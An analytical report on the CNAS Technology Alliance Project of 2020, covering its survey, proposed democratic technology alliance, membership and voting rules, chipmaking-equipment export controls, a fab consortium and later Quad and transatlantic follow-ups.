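# The CNAS Technology Alliance Project and its plan for technology cooperation among democracies

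## The project, its partners and how it gathered opinion

The Technology Alliance Project was a research project of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. In 2020 it produced a plan for the leading democracies to make technology policy together. *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020), the project's main report, proposed a technology alliance, a standing group of the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders and officials would meet regularly to agree on policy for semiconductor chips, artificial intelligence, telecommunications networks and technical standards, without signing a treaty or forming a military pact. The plan was largely a response to China, whose government was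 spending heavily on the same technologies and, in the authors' view, using them to strengthen authoritarian rule at home and abroad.

### People and money

Martijn Rasser led the project. He had been a senior intelligence officer and analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, then chief of staff at an investment research firm, then director of analysis at Kyndi, an AI startup. He joined CNAS as a senior fellow in 2019.

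To gather European and Asian opinion as well as American, CNAS worked with partners in Berlin and Tokyo. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), in Berlin, researches contemporary China for a European audience. Its analyst Rebecca Arcesati, who studies how Chinese technology policy affects Europe, became one of the three project leads. Shin Oya of the Asia Pacific Initiative (API), a think tank in Tokyo, was another. He also held a post at the Japan Bank for International Cooperation. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded the project.

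### The setting in 2020

Huawei, a Chinese company, makes equipment for mobile phone networks, and in 2020 governments were deciding whether to allow it into 5G, the fifth generation of those networks. Rasser argued in CNAS's *Networked* (2021) that the Chinese Communist Party can control Huawei, so the equipment might be used for spying or, worse, for crippling the power grids and water supplies that would come to depend on 5G. Australia and Japan acted early against Huawei. The United States acted later, then lobbied its allies hard to follow. Rasser and colleagues complained that it often did so without offering positive incentives. China also applied pressure, and its ambassador in Berlin warned that a ban could hurt German car sales in China. In May 2020, reports emerged that the British government was considering a group of ten democracies, a "D10", to support other suppliers of 5G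 equipment.

The pandemic added a second worry. Shortages showed how easily supply chains broke, and legislators in North America, Europe and Asia called for bringing factories home. When Australia asked for an investigation into the coronavirus outbreak, China put a tariff of 80.5 per cent on Australian barley. *Common Code* treated the tariff as a sign of how Beijing could use trade as a weapon. One response was decoupling, which means cutting trade, investment and research ties with China, either entirely or in chosen sectors. Rasser and colleagues rejected total decoupling as unworkable and thought even selective decoupling would be costly and politically risky. They preferred "managed interdependence", in which countries would go on trading but spread the supply of essential goods over more places. They feared that democracies acting separately would slide into protectionism against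 one another.

Chips were an obvious candidate for joint action. *Common Code* estimates that a chip factory, or fab, costs between $10 billion and $20 billion. The machines a fab needs are chipmaking equipment, which the paper calls "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", or SME. An export control is a legal rule that forbids the sale of specified goods or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. The plainest argument for coordinating these controls is that if one country restricts a machine while another goes on selling it, the buyer simply changes supplier.

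It is harder to settle whether this needed a new body. The team reviewed fifteen existing organisations and found each too large, too narrow or built for another purpose. The OECD, a club of 37 mostly rich countries, was a good place to discuss the responsible use of AI but too big and diffuse to make decisions quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, gave its members little reason to share the information that such controls depend on. The G7 was closest to the size the team wanted. At the launch event, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020), Arcesati said the team had passed over the G7 because it left out some leading technology powers and had done little on technology policy.

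The authors also looked at four newer initiatives, including the British D10 idea and the Quad, an informal grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, and took them as signs of interest in cooperation. A sceptic could equally see them as a reason to build on an existing effort. The authors decided against remaking the G7 because it would need new members and would lose its original purpose, but they left the cost of their own alternative to later research.

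### How the team gathered opinion

CNAS had settled the largest question, whether to propose a new body, before the consultation was over. When CNAS (2020) announced the partnership on 30 April, with two of the three workshops already due or done, it said the project "proposes the creation of a technology policy coordination body". The body's structure, its membership and the technologies it should deal with remained open.

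The work ran from March to June 2020. It began with a CNAS discussion draft on why the world needed a new organisation for technology policy and how one might run. The draft covered membership, structure, governance and possible areas of work, and the three leads posted it on Google Docs for comment. They then held three online workshops, in March, April and May, timed to suit Washington, Tokyo and Berlin in turn. Companies were invited to all three because export controls and rearranged supply chains would affect them first.

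Midway through this work, from 14 April to 11 May, the team ran a survey of 22 multiple-choice and open questions so that people could give their views in confidence. Meanwhile, the team reviewed existing organisations, and each lead spoke one-to-one with officials, executives and scholars. By the team's count, nearly 200 people took part in some way.

Some of those 200 people took part in both the workshops and the survey. One survey respondent complained that everyone on the "Japan-focused conference call" had put forward a pet issue, and another referred to the list of topics in "the doc". Some of the reported agreement between the workshops and the survey therefore comes from the same people giving their views twice.

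The conversations changed how the team framed its case. Ainikki Riikonen, a CNAS research assistant and co-author, recalled at CNAS's launch event that officials in Washington talked about great power competition, while foreign participants talked more about a shared and prosperous future. The team tried to combine the two in its report, which presents the alliance as a way to make democracies more innovative and competitive and devotes much of its detail to China.

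### Who answered the survey

The team sent the survey to 643 people and 66 replied, about one in ten.

| Region | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Where the replies came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 407 | 40 | 10% | United States 40 |
| Europe | 185 | 23 | 12% | Germany 10, Belgium 4, Italy 2, Netherlands 2, United Kingdom 2, Finland 1, Poland 1, Switzerland 1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 51 | 3 | 6% | Japan 2, Australia 1 |

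No replies came from Canada, France or South Korea, three of the ten countries the authors wanted as members. North America received 63 per cent of the invitations and returned 61 per cent of the answers, so the American majority among respondents reflected the mailing list. Asia accounted for few of the invitations and few of the answers. Respondents were better spread by employer, with 22 in government, 18 in think tanks, 11 in industry, 9 in academia and a handful in international organisations, civil society and elsewhere.

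The fifth question was the one that mattered most for the project's case. The team asked whether respondents saw a need for a new grouping to improve coordination on technology policy among like-minded democracies. Fifty-two people answered:

- 37 chose "urgently needed in principle";
- 13 thought it would help but was not a priority;
- none said no;
- 2 wrote an answer of their own.

This result is much weaker evidence of near-unanimity than it appears to be. The 37 are 71 per cent of those who answered the question but only 6 per cent of those who received it. The other 577 people on the list may have been hostile, indifferent or busy, and there is no way to tell which from the results. People who liked the idea of a technology alliance were probably more willing than others to spend time on a questionnaire about one. The organisers also chose whom to ask rather than sampling at random,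 so no margin of error applies, and more replies gathered in the same way would not have solved the problem.

The consultation opened with a draft paper in which CNAS argued that a new organisation was necessary, and the survey covered the same topics. People who had read the paper judged the proposal with the arguments for it fresh in mind and no opposing paper to compare. This is a normal way to improve a plan, but it makes demand for the plan look higher than it is, by an amount that nobody can now work out.

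The question's wording tilted the result further towards an alliance. The only negative answer offered was "No, there are effective channels for that purpose", which did not suit anyone who thought the existing channels were poor but still opposed an alliance. Nobody chose it, but at least one respondent expressed opposition under "other". This person agreed that like-minded countries should coordinate but "completely" disagreed with what they took to be the purpose, a technological decoupling from China, which they thought contrary to European interests. They wanted the United States to stop leaving existing organisations and to seek agreement with China within them. A second respondent wrote, more mildly, that the OECD handled many such matters well, though not those involving national security. Another participant wrote at the end of the survey that China should be involved.

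The published results give only totals, so readers cannot tell whether Europeans were less enthusiastic than Americans. Fourteen of the 66 respondents skipped the question. Even if all fourteen were American, 26 of the 52 answers came from Americans, so at least half of the answers came from a country that would hold one vote in ten in the proposed body. From the sixth question onward, the team mostly asked how the alliance should work, including whom to admit and how to vote. Most of the later multiple-choice questions drew 48 answers.

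The survey is useful as a collection of comments from interested specialists, a third of them in government. None of the 52 respondents said the existing channels were enough, which is modest evidence of dissatisfaction, at least in the circles the organisers could reach. The written comments also included objections that Rasser and his colleagues had to consider. But officials who answered in confidence did not commit their ministries, and the replies do not show whether France, Canada or South Korea would join. Rasser and his colleagues concluded that the project's results "show there is widespread interest and support" for a new approach. The replies do show interest among people who chose to take part, but they cannot establish support across the proposed membership. Rasser was more careful at the launch, where he presented the report as the start of a conversation and expected people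 to disagree with parts of it.

### What the project produced, and when it ended

In April 2020 CNAS planned two final documents: a working paper for senior officials in the proposed member countries, and a public report. The project's own output, so far as it is public, is short:

- **Spring 2020:** the discussion draft, posted online for comment.
- **30 April 2020:** the announcement of the partnership with MERICS and API.
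- **21 October 2020:** *Common Code*, with the survey results as an appendix, and an online launch event the same day.

Before the proposal was published, Allen-Ebrahimian (2020) described a version of it in *How democracies can push back on China's growing tech dominance*, written for the news site Axios on 15 September. Around the launch, the team was privately briefing government leaders on three continents, and it planned further talks with industry for November and December.

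Several other CNAS publications cover similar ground and are easy to mistake for the project's work, but they had other sponsors or other authors. Kliman, FitzGerald and colleagues (2020) published *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base*, on technology cooperation among allies, in March 2020, as the project was starting. Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, and Jared Cohen proposed a twelve-member "T-12" in Foreign Affairs (2020) a week before *Common Code* came out. *Networked*, which Rasser published on 19 January 2021, is the easiest to mistake because CNAS displays it on the project's own page. However, the Australian National University commissioned it on behalf of Australia's foreign ministry, and its subject is the Quad. Curtis and Rasser (2021) wrote *A Techno-Diplomacy Strategy for Telecommunications in the Indo-Pacific* for the same Australian series that September. These works are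 still relevant to the project because Rasser carried ideas from one to the next.

The project's page gives no closing date. It describes *Common Code* as the "first report of the project", and the only other report it lists is *Networked*. Nothing listed there is later than January 2021. The project most likely wound down around the end of 2020, once the follow-up talks were due to have taken place.

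Rasser stayed at CNAS for two more years and became director of its technology and national security programme in June 2021. CNAS (2023) still listed him as director on 8 February 2023. By 13 April he had left after "nearly four years" at the think tank and was managing director of Datenna, an open-source intelligence company, according to his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Rasser, 2023). In it, he still called for an alliance of tech-leading democracies and referred the commissioners to *Common Code* for what it should look like.

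## The proposed alliance: purpose, members and rules

Rasser and colleagues make the case for a technology alliance in four steps:

1. Countries that lead in technologies such as AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and telecommunications will gain economic, military and political strength for decades.
2. No democracy can lead in all of these alone, because the talent, money and supply chains lie in too many countries.
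3. No existing organisation can coordinate the democracies' policies across the whole range.
4. The leading democracies should therefore create a new one.

CNAS assumed the claim about national power from the start and did not set out to test it. The claim is common and probably right in broad terms, but it covers two kinds of leadership, inventing a technology and putting it to use. A country that leads in use can rely on foreign machines as long as someone will sell them.

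No democracy can act effectively alone. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together make about 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, for example, so none of the three can control the supply by itself. But countries that depend on one another may still want different things. A government whose companies sell the machines may disagree with one that fears what the buyer will do with them, even though both have good reason to talk.

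The case for a new organisation, as opposed to closer cooperation, is the weakest part of the argument. Rasser and colleagues complained about the OECD's size and Wassenaar's weak information-sharing, and also that governments find controls on sensitive technology hard to write into law and even harder to enforce. These legal and enforcement problems are inherent in the subject, and the ten proposed members, all of which already belong to Wassenaar, would face them in a new body too. The new body would at least exclude Russia, which is also a Wassenaar member.

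The rejection of the G7 is harder to defend. All seven of its countries are on the project's list of ten, so the "extensive restructuring" that Rasser and colleagues feared would only mean admitting Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later suggested adding the same three countries. In CSIS's *Building A Tech Alliance*, he argued that starting from the G7 would ease worries about sovereignty, and noted that Wassenaar itself grew out of G7 talks. The G7 was also no longer a purely economic club. Rasser and colleagues note in their own appendix that it had long since taken up Syria, North Korea's nuclear weapons and climate change, and that its technology ministers had agreed in May 2020 to set up a Global Partnership on AI.

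### How the alliance would work

Each of the ten countries would have one vote. The EU would be a member without a vote, free to join in agreed projects where it has the legal powers to do so. The members would sign no treaty. A small permanent secretariat would organise meetings and manage whatever the members had agreed to do, and the rest of the work would fall to people at four levels:

- leaders and ministers, meeting once a year to set the direction;
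- senior officials, meeting every quarter to set goals;
- mid-level officials, meeting as needed to guide the work;
- temporary working groups of specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society, who would study each question and recommend what to do.

This design fits the survey fairly well. Of the 48 people who answered a question on structure, 16 wanted an umbrella organisation with a small secretariat, 11 wanted an informal mechanism for sharing information and coordinating policy, and 10 preferred a regime like Wassenaar. Only 5 wanted a full international organisation, with or without powers of enforcement. Rasser said at CNAS's launch event that workshop participants had also advised against a treaty or a headquarters building. He thought a US president who took up the idea could bring the leaders to a first meeting in about a year.

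Despite its name, the proposed alliance does not include a commitment to collective defence like NATO's. When the moderator asked whether members might adopt one, Oya replied that describing the plan as a first step towards it would be an overstatement, and harmful.

### A decision that one member opposes

Suppose the United States proposes that all members stop selling a certain chipmaking machine to China, and the Netherlands, whose companies make the machine, objects. A working group considers the proposal first. It includes people from the companies that would lose sales, since the plan calls for involving industry early. The specialists may well agree on what the machine does and which chips it makes possible, but they can still disagree about the ban.

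The proposal then goes to the senior officials at their quarterly meeting, where it stalls. Rasser and colleagues wanted consensus for every course of action, and they expected decisions that align national regulations, such as a shared export control, to require unanimity. The leaders can take up the proposal at their annual meeting and press the Dutch prime minister to agree, but they cannot overrule the Netherlands, and without its agreement the secretariat has nothing to carry out.

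None of the three conceivable ways around the objection works well for export controls. First, the Netherlands could abstain, but the plan does not specify whether a country that abstains must apply the control. If it need not, the Netherlands could still export the machine. Second, the willing members could go ahead by themselves. The plan favors this idea, which comes from the "pathfinder" projects of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, but defers it until the alliance has matured. This approach suits a joint research prize, which two countries can fund without the other eight, but does little for an export ban that the selling country has not joined. Third, the members could adopt majority voting, but without a treaty, an outvoted government would have no legal duty to obey.

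One survey respondent anticipated the problem, writing that a binding restriction was "probably never going to be agreed by consensus". The respondent suggested binding only the countries that voted in favour, or settling for a political declaration.

Respondents as a whole leaned away from the rule that the authors chose. Asked how the alliance should make decisions, 48 people answered:

| Preferred rule | Answers |
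|---|---|
| Consensus, with the possibility to abstain | 15 |
| Majority | 11 |
| Qualified majority (more than a bare majority) | 9 |
| No binding decisions | 6 |
| Other | 6 |
| Unanimity | 1 |

In total, 20 respondents favoured some form of majority voting and 16 favoured consensus or unanimity. The gap is small, and the sample does not support firm conclusions. Still, the totals do not support the statement by Rasser and colleagues that the comments of workshop and survey participants reflected the need for consensus. The 29 respondents who favoured "one member, one vote" do not settle the matter, since that phrase fits majority rule just as well as consensus, which would give each member a veto.

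There is still a decent argument for the veto. A government that fears pressure from Washington can join without giving anything up, because it keeps the ability to refuse that it has outside the alliance. It also gains a regular place to bargain, where the others might offer something in return for its lost sales. This is worth having, but the authors expected more from consensus: an end to "fractious, ad hoc decisionmaking". The veto also doesn't address the concern of Akira Amari, a senior legislator in Japan's ruling party, who said in a video for CNAS's launch that authoritarian governments decide far faster than democracies do.

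### Who would belong

Rasser and colleagues looked for large economies with broad technological abilities, a commitment to liberal democracy and human rights, and existing defence and intelligence ties. Two other lists were circulating in 2020, the British D10 and the T-12 of Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine. *Unite technodemocracies* (Le Grand Continent, 2021) lists the T-12's members. The three plans differ in membership, but eight countries appear in all of them: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

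| Plan | Added to the eight | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Technology alliance | Italy, Netherlands | Member without a vote |
| British D10 | India, Italy | Not a member |
| T-12 | Finland, India, Israel, Sweden | Not a member |

The project's list is the best of the three for export controls on chipmaking equipment because it is the only one that includes the Netherlands. The choice among middle-sized European countries looks arbitrary for almost any purpose other than chips. When the British idea surfaced, the Carnegie Endowment (2020), another Washington think tank, suggested letting Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland attend occasionally, depending on the topic.

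Participants from European countries that were not on the list argued strongly for including the EU, since the European Commission writes much of Europe's technology policy and funds a good deal of its research. The authors agreed, but made the EU an observer on decisions that would first need consensus among its own member states. Only 12 of 48 survey respondents picked the EU as a core member, while 24 picked its two or three most innovative economies. Atlantic Council's *From the G7 to a D10* (2021) proposes a different D-10 that includes the EU alongside the G7 countries, Australia and South Korea.

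India was the largest democracy left off the project's list of founders. Rasser and colleagues considered inviting India but decided against it. They cited its tradition of nonalignment and informal conversations with Indian officials in March 2020, which suggested that India would decline. They named it as the logical country to add later. By the launch in October, they were less sure of their decision. Oya said at the CNAS event that the situation was changing fast and that India hoped to attract Japanese companies leaving China. Rasser thought India might want a seat "from day one". If India joined later, it would need the agreement of all ten founders.

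Taiwan is neither a proposed member nor one of the eight countries named as possible partners on particular technologies, including Estonia and Israel. Yet the report describes Taiwan's role in the chip market as "outsized" and devotes a paragraph to its exposure to Chinese espionage, sabotage or blockade. It gives no reason for leaving Taiwan out. The most likely one is diplomatic, since none of the ten proposed members formally recognises Taiwan as a state. These ten countries would discuss how to protect Taiwan's chip industry, and how much new capacity to build elsewhere, with no settled place for Taiwan in the discussion. One survey respondent put Taiwan on a list of core members.

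### A plan about China, or not

The authors wanted the alliance to make democracies more competitive and inventive in their own right. They insisted that its main purpose should not be "taking reactive measures to put China down". Rasser had made a similar point to Allen-Ebrahimian a month earlier, contrasting outcompeting rivals with "blocking and putting down your competitors".

The agenda only partly supports this. Rasser and colleagues give the alliance five priorities for its first years. Diversifying supply chains, funding digital networks in poorer countries and setting shared norms for surveillance technology would all be useful even if China were no threat, and the norms would apply to the democracies' own police. The other two, protecting technology and reforming the bodies that set technical standards, respond almost entirely to Chinese conduct. They include export controls aimed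 at China, measures against bloc voting by Chinese companies, and a joint database of Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology. The database would name companies, institutes and individuals with links to China's army and security services.

The authors put joint research, the most constructive thing such a group could do, on their longer-term list. They said they had no specific recommendations on it because the project had been short. At least one survey respondent had advised starting with a shared civilian research project, perhaps in AI, rather than a "joint defensive measure such as export controls". Of 52 respondents, 29 rated the need for action on norms and standards "very high", compared with 15 for technology protection.

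Some of this comes from trying to write for both Washington, which was concerned with great power competition, and its partners, which were concerned with shared prosperity. Riikonen thought these aims were closely connected. They are connected, but they lead to different first projects, and a European ministry nervous about its trade with China would judge the alliance by those projects.

The survey respondent who objected to decoupling answered in the spring, before the final text existed. At the CNAS launch, Oya explained why the published plan rejects complete decoupling. He argued that cutting all ties would weaken the democracies' economies, and that a weak economy cannot support national security. He wanted strict protection for truly critical technologies and trade in the rest.

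The effect on trade then depends on which technologies count as critical, which the report leaves the alliance to decide. A short list would leave most trade alone, but one that grew every year would gradually bring about the decoupling that the respondent feared. When asked at the launch whether the alliance could work with China on any area of technology, Arcesati and Riikonen named none and talked about sharing information on technology theft. The written report, however, says that better protection would let "much-needed" scientific exchanges with China continue safely.

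### The launch debate and later critics

Fontaine opened the launch by listing the objections he expected: existing groups were enough, democracies disagreed too much about privacy and free speech, and a club of democracies would provoke autocracies. He found none of them convincing, chiefly because the stakes were so high. High stakes are a reason to want an alliance to work, but they don't show that it would.

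Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament then at Stanford University, gave the keynote and publicly disagreed with the plan. She also wanted a coalition, but one built around a democratic way of governing technology, whereas the project chose countries for their technological capacity. She worried most about the power of private technology companies over elections, public services and speech, an issue that hardly figures among the project's priorities. She also warned that "engaging or peeling off" individual EU states could undermine the EU just as it was learning to act as a geopolitical power.

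Rasser answered that the EU had no vote because the alliance had to be nimble, and he asked how it could avoid being slowed down if 27 countries each had a voice. Schaake replied that the 27 already share many rules. She said a smaller group might agree more easily but lack the scale to have any effect on the world. Rasser called this a "point well taken" and did not defend the rule further.

The best membership depends on the kind of decision. Three countries are nearly enough to control chipmaking equipment, and including all 27 EU members would only slow them down. But the influence of rules for data and online platforms depends on the size of the market they cover, and in Europe the EU largely holds the powers to make those rules. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made this point about the various "T-10" and "T-12" plans in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*,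 published soon after the American election of 2020. He argued that a group could organise itself to deny China advanced technology or to promote democratic norms, but would struggle to do both with limited time and staff. He added that a club of rich democracies would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where Chinese companies were competing for influence.

The plan for the technology alliance partly addressed this by providing for outside partners, though those it named included none of Feldstein's three swing states. Rasser went further in *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies*, published in October 2021 by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. He said that the alliance must not become "an exclusive club of western democracies" and should work with partners in the Indo-Pacific, Africa and Latin America. He also responded to the charge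 that the United States would dominate. American companies depend on others for chips and telecommunications equipment, he argued, so every member would have some leverage. He added that Europeans should think of sovereignty as something that democracies share.

Lewis doubted that Europeans would see it that way. In the CSIS essay he called Europe the crux of the problem, because officials there use "tech sovereignty" to mean independence from the United States as well as from China. He wrote that other countries do not share the goal of preserving American dominance, and that a crusade against China has limited appeal in Europe and Asia.

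Graham Webster and Justin Sherman objected to the defensive outlook of such groupings. Their paper *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* noted that the Quad's leaders left the word "China" out of their 2021 summit statements, although China's rise was the obvious reason for the group. According to Democracy Digest's *A ‘multilateral democratic counterweight’ to digital authoritarians*, they argued that new clubs of democracies might help members find common ground, but could as easily become "diplomatic busywork" while the members went on disagreeing. They urged democracies not to give up on an open internet. Their warning about priorities is fair, but it doesn't address the sale of chipmaking equipment.

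The deepest disagreement is over whether members can trust one another. Rasser explained at the CNAS launch that he wanted democracies as members because governments under the rule of law "will not arbitrarily cut you off" from a factory you depend on. The plan for shared supply chains depends on this being true, especially of the United States, its strongest member. Some people in the proposed member countries now doubt this. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Canada and Europe need to build a firewall against US tech coercion* also calls for a technology alliance of democracies, but one that would protect Canada and Europe from Washington.

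## What the reports proposed for chips and AI

The most concrete proposals in *Common Code* concern chips. It proposes that the members jointly restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and pool money for new fabs outside Taiwan. It discusses AI throughout but proposes much less for it.

### Joint controls on chipmaking equipment

In 2020 China was investing heavily in designing and making its own chips. Rasser and colleagues believed it could not succeed without foreign machines and know-how. They thought the democracies would keep their lead if Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which made 90 per cent of the machines, restricted sales together. They wanted to control only a short, clearly defined list of technologies, with every member protecting each item to the same standard.

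The common standard matters because some machines have substitutes. Suppose that countries A and B each have a company that makes a certain machine, and that a fab can use either version. Chinese fabs buy ten a year at $50 million each and divide their orders equally. With these invented figures, annual sales to China would be:

| Who refuses to sell | Machines China gets | A's sales | B's sales |
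|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | $250 million | $250 million |
| A alone | 10 | 0 | $500 million |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A refuses alone, it loses $250 million a year and China still gets its ten machines, perhaps after a delay while B's company expands. The extra sales also give A's rival more money to spend on its next model. If both refuse, China gets no machines.

A joint refusal is hard to maintain, however, because either country could start selling again and take the whole $500 million, twice what it earned before the ban. So paying B's company for its lost sales would not remove the temptation. A would also want to know that B was enforcing the ban, and the plan provides for members to exchange information on enforcement and violations. All members would first have to agree to the ban under the alliance's consensus rule.

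The 90 per cent figure is a share of the whole equipment market, but a fab needs many kinds of machine, and how well a control works depends on who makes each kind. In 2020 the Dutch company ASML was the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, so the Netherlands could stop those sales without Japan's help. For simpler machines that companies outside the three countries also make, even a joint refusal might achieve little. Rasser and colleagues did not assess the machines one by one or specify whether the controls would cover spare parts and repairs, which matter for the machines that Chinese fabs already own.

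### The fab consortium

The second chip proposal was a consortium through which members would pool money to set up production lines in several countries. Chip plants are expensive even for governments, and the authors thought too much of the world's capacity was in Taiwan, which China could blockade. They pointed to an agreement between the United States and TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, as an example of building capacity elsewhere. They wanted some of the new plants to make the most advanced chips.

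The consortium was also meant to help offset the cost of the export controls. Rasser and colleagues did not explain how it would do this. Most likely, equipment makers would sell the consortium's fabs the machines they could no longer sell to China.

In the example above, the consortium would have to buy ten machines every year to replace the lost sales. A fab buys most of its equipment when it opens or expands, so one new fab would help for a few years and then much less. The orders also might not go to the companies that lost sales, since a firm that sells machines to China for making older kinds of chips gains little from a leading-edge fab in Germany. The project also suggested joint research on new chip designs and materials to offset the costs, but research would take years to produce any sales.

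The plan does not settle the hardest questions about the consortium, including how much each country would pay, who would own and run the fabs, which chips they would make, and whose orders would come first in a shortage. It also gives no method for choosing sites. Most governments would rather have a $15 billion factory at home than help pay for one abroad, and under the consensus rule any of them could delay a list of sites that left it out.

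The survey gave the idea moderate support. Respondents rated the importance of possible areas of cooperation, and 52 people answered:

| Area | Very high | High | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain diversity and security | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| Sharing information, for example on espionage and technology theft | 29 | 17 | 46 |
| Technology assessment, for example of AI in warfare | 12 | 28 | 40 |
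| Export controls | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| Investment screening | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Semiconductor fab consortium | 14 | 21 | 35 |

Nearly everyone wanted safer supply chains, but far fewer were enthusiastic about building fabs together, and 13 were neutral. These views are compatible because a country can also make its supply safer through stockpiles, spare capacity for emergencies and moving production home, all of which Rasser and colleagues list. The rating for export controls is only indirect evidence on the equipment proposal, since the question covered such controls in general and did not mention chipmaking machines.

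One respondent suggested SEMATECH as a model, a consortium of American chip companies with government funding that the respondent thought had worked well against Japanese competition. But SEMATECH's founders were all American, so they did not have to divide factories among ten countries.

### Databases, finance and standards

The remaining priorities would mostly cost less than fabs. Rasser and colleagues proposed a joint database of China's legal and illegal efforts to acquire technology, with a list of warning signs that companies and universities could use to check prospective partners. Members would also try to agree on which technologies count as "critical". The proposals included a "multinational investment mechanism" for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, preferably run by coordinating members' existing lending agencies, because founding a new one would meet more political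 resistance. Members would certify projects under the Blue Dot Network, which Australia, Japan and the United States had set up to identify transparent and financially sound development projects. Rasser and colleagues also objected to China subsidising its companies' participation in setting technical standards and requiring them to back a candidate chosen in advance. They wanted democracies to press for rules against bloc voting and to help their own companies send full delegations, although such help would be rather similar to the Chinese subsidies they objected to.

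### AI in "Common Code"

Rasser and colleagues deal with AI in four main ways:

- AI is one of their reasons for an alliance, partly because they feared that China would use it for surveillance and export the equipment to other authoritarian governments.
- They wanted common norms for surveillance technology, starting with facial recognition. Members would agree on what uses are acceptable, what uses they cannot tolerate and what legal protections people should have, then promote these norms abroad.
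- They wanted guidelines on research with partners in non-democratic countries. These would deal with ethical and human rights risks, particularly in "frontier applications of AI and biotechnology".
- They suggested working with the Global Partnership on AI on norms, and they saw the OECD as another possible partner.

The dangers the reports describe come from governments and companies that use working technology for bad purposes. The reports do not discuss AI accidents or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

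One survey respondent wanted like-minded states to exchange information on how they test and verify military AI, and another named "trustworthy AI" as the first priority. Forty of the 52 respondents rated joint technology assessment as high or very high in importance, and the survey's example of it was the likely course of AI in warfare. Export controls rated slightly lower, but the authors still put technology forecasting on their longer-term list. Their examples of what to forecast include smart cities and a divided internet, but none covers how AI systems might fail.

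The reports also do not connect AI with the chip proposals. Training a large AI system takes many advanced chips, so a country that cannot make or buy them will find it harder to build such a system. This later became a central argument for chip controls. In 2020, Rasser and colleagues defended the equipment controls only as a way to stay ahead in chipmaking.

One survey respondent preferred to begin with 5G because "hardware and protocols are narrower than algorithms like AI". Hardware was also a practical place to start because customs officers can stop a machine at a port, while an algorithm can leave the country by email.

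### The Quad version

Rasser used the phrase "techno-democratic statecraft" in *Common Code* without defining it. Three months later he set it out in CNAS's *Networked*, his report on technology policy for Australia and the Quad, as a policy with seven qualities:

- proactive, so that each country chooses its priorities by its own needs and does not simply chase a competitor;
- all-inclusive, treating research money, education and skilled workers as parts of one policy;
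- whole of society, with governments supporting basic research and stepping in when companies do not make what the country needs;
- flexible, combining help for industry with protective measures such as export controls;
- values-driven, meaning that decisions respect human rights and political freedoms;
- multilateral, because no country has all the necessary knowledge;
- pragmatic, so that democracies can work with other governments where their interests agree, as with China and Russia on climate change.

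Most of this was already implicit in the plan for the technology alliance. The list reasonably describes a good policy, but it gives little help with a difficult choice. A Dutch minister deciding whether to ban the export of a machine would learn that export controls can be part of a good policy, but not how much lost trade is too much. The last quality is the most useful addition, because at the launch of *Common Code* the team had struggled to name anything on which the alliance might work with China.

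Rasser called semiconductors a key enabling technology, along with 5G and AI, but he left out the earlier proposals for equipment controls and a fab consortium, probably because the partners had changed. The Quad includes Japan and the United States but not the Netherlands, and Australia, whose government he was writing for, has a very small chip industry. He suggested instead that the United States join the Supply Chain Resilience Initiative, an effort by Japan, Australia and India to depend less on China for many kinds of goods.

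For AI, Rasser proposed a Quad research cloud that would give researchers shared access to computers and data. Many researchers could not get enough computing power, and the amount used in the most advanced AI research had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to OpenAI figures he cited. He modelled the proposal on a national research cloud for American academics that Congress was then discussing. The four countries would also pool standardised datasets for training AI systems. Privacy law would limit what they could share, though Rasser hoped that new forms of encryption would let researchers train on sensitive data without seeing its contents.

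Rasser's proposal for a cloud shared by four countries partly filled the gap that *Common Code* had left on joint research. A cloud is also easier to share than a chip factory, because researchers in all four countries can use it wherever the computers are. Rasser did not estimate its cost or explain how the four governments would divide the computing time.

In *Networked* he also briefly discussed AI safety, observing that democracies and authoritarian states shared "a general desire for AI systems that are safe to use". His "pragmatic" quality would seem to allow some cooperation with China on that basis, but he suggested none. Elsewhere he wrote that this was "not a science fiction world of technology run amok", because people invent technologies and use them as tools. If AI is only a tool, policy has to deal mainly with who uses it and for what, and the recommendations in both reports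 follow that view.

### Telecommunications and the Atlantic partners

Curtis and Rasser narrowed the Quad's agenda further in September 2021, to 5G and undersea cables. They agreed that the Quad should examine AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, but they focused on areas where the four countries had already begun to cooperate. They favoured open radio access networks, in which equipment from different makers works together. An operator that buys a conventional network is usually tied to one supplier for about ten years. They admitted that the open systems still needed work on security and performance in crowded cities.

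Curtis and Rasser wanted the Quad to give financial or diplomatic support to any Indo-Pacific country that Beijing punished for giving up Chinese technology. This would also have helped the chip plan, because the compensation proposed in *Common Code* covered the cost of protecting technology but not the losses of barley farmers or carmakers if China retaliated against them. A government that banned equipment sales would have to consider both kinds of loss.

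On 30 August 2022, CNAS (2022) published *Lighting the Path* by Carisa Nietsche, Rasser and five colleagues. The report sets out a framework for a technology strategy for the United States and Europe, covering seven areas that include AI and semiconductors. According to CNAS's *Developing a Transatlantic Technology Strategy*, the project behind the report was meant to recommend joint innovation as well as defensive measures, mainly export controls and investment screening.

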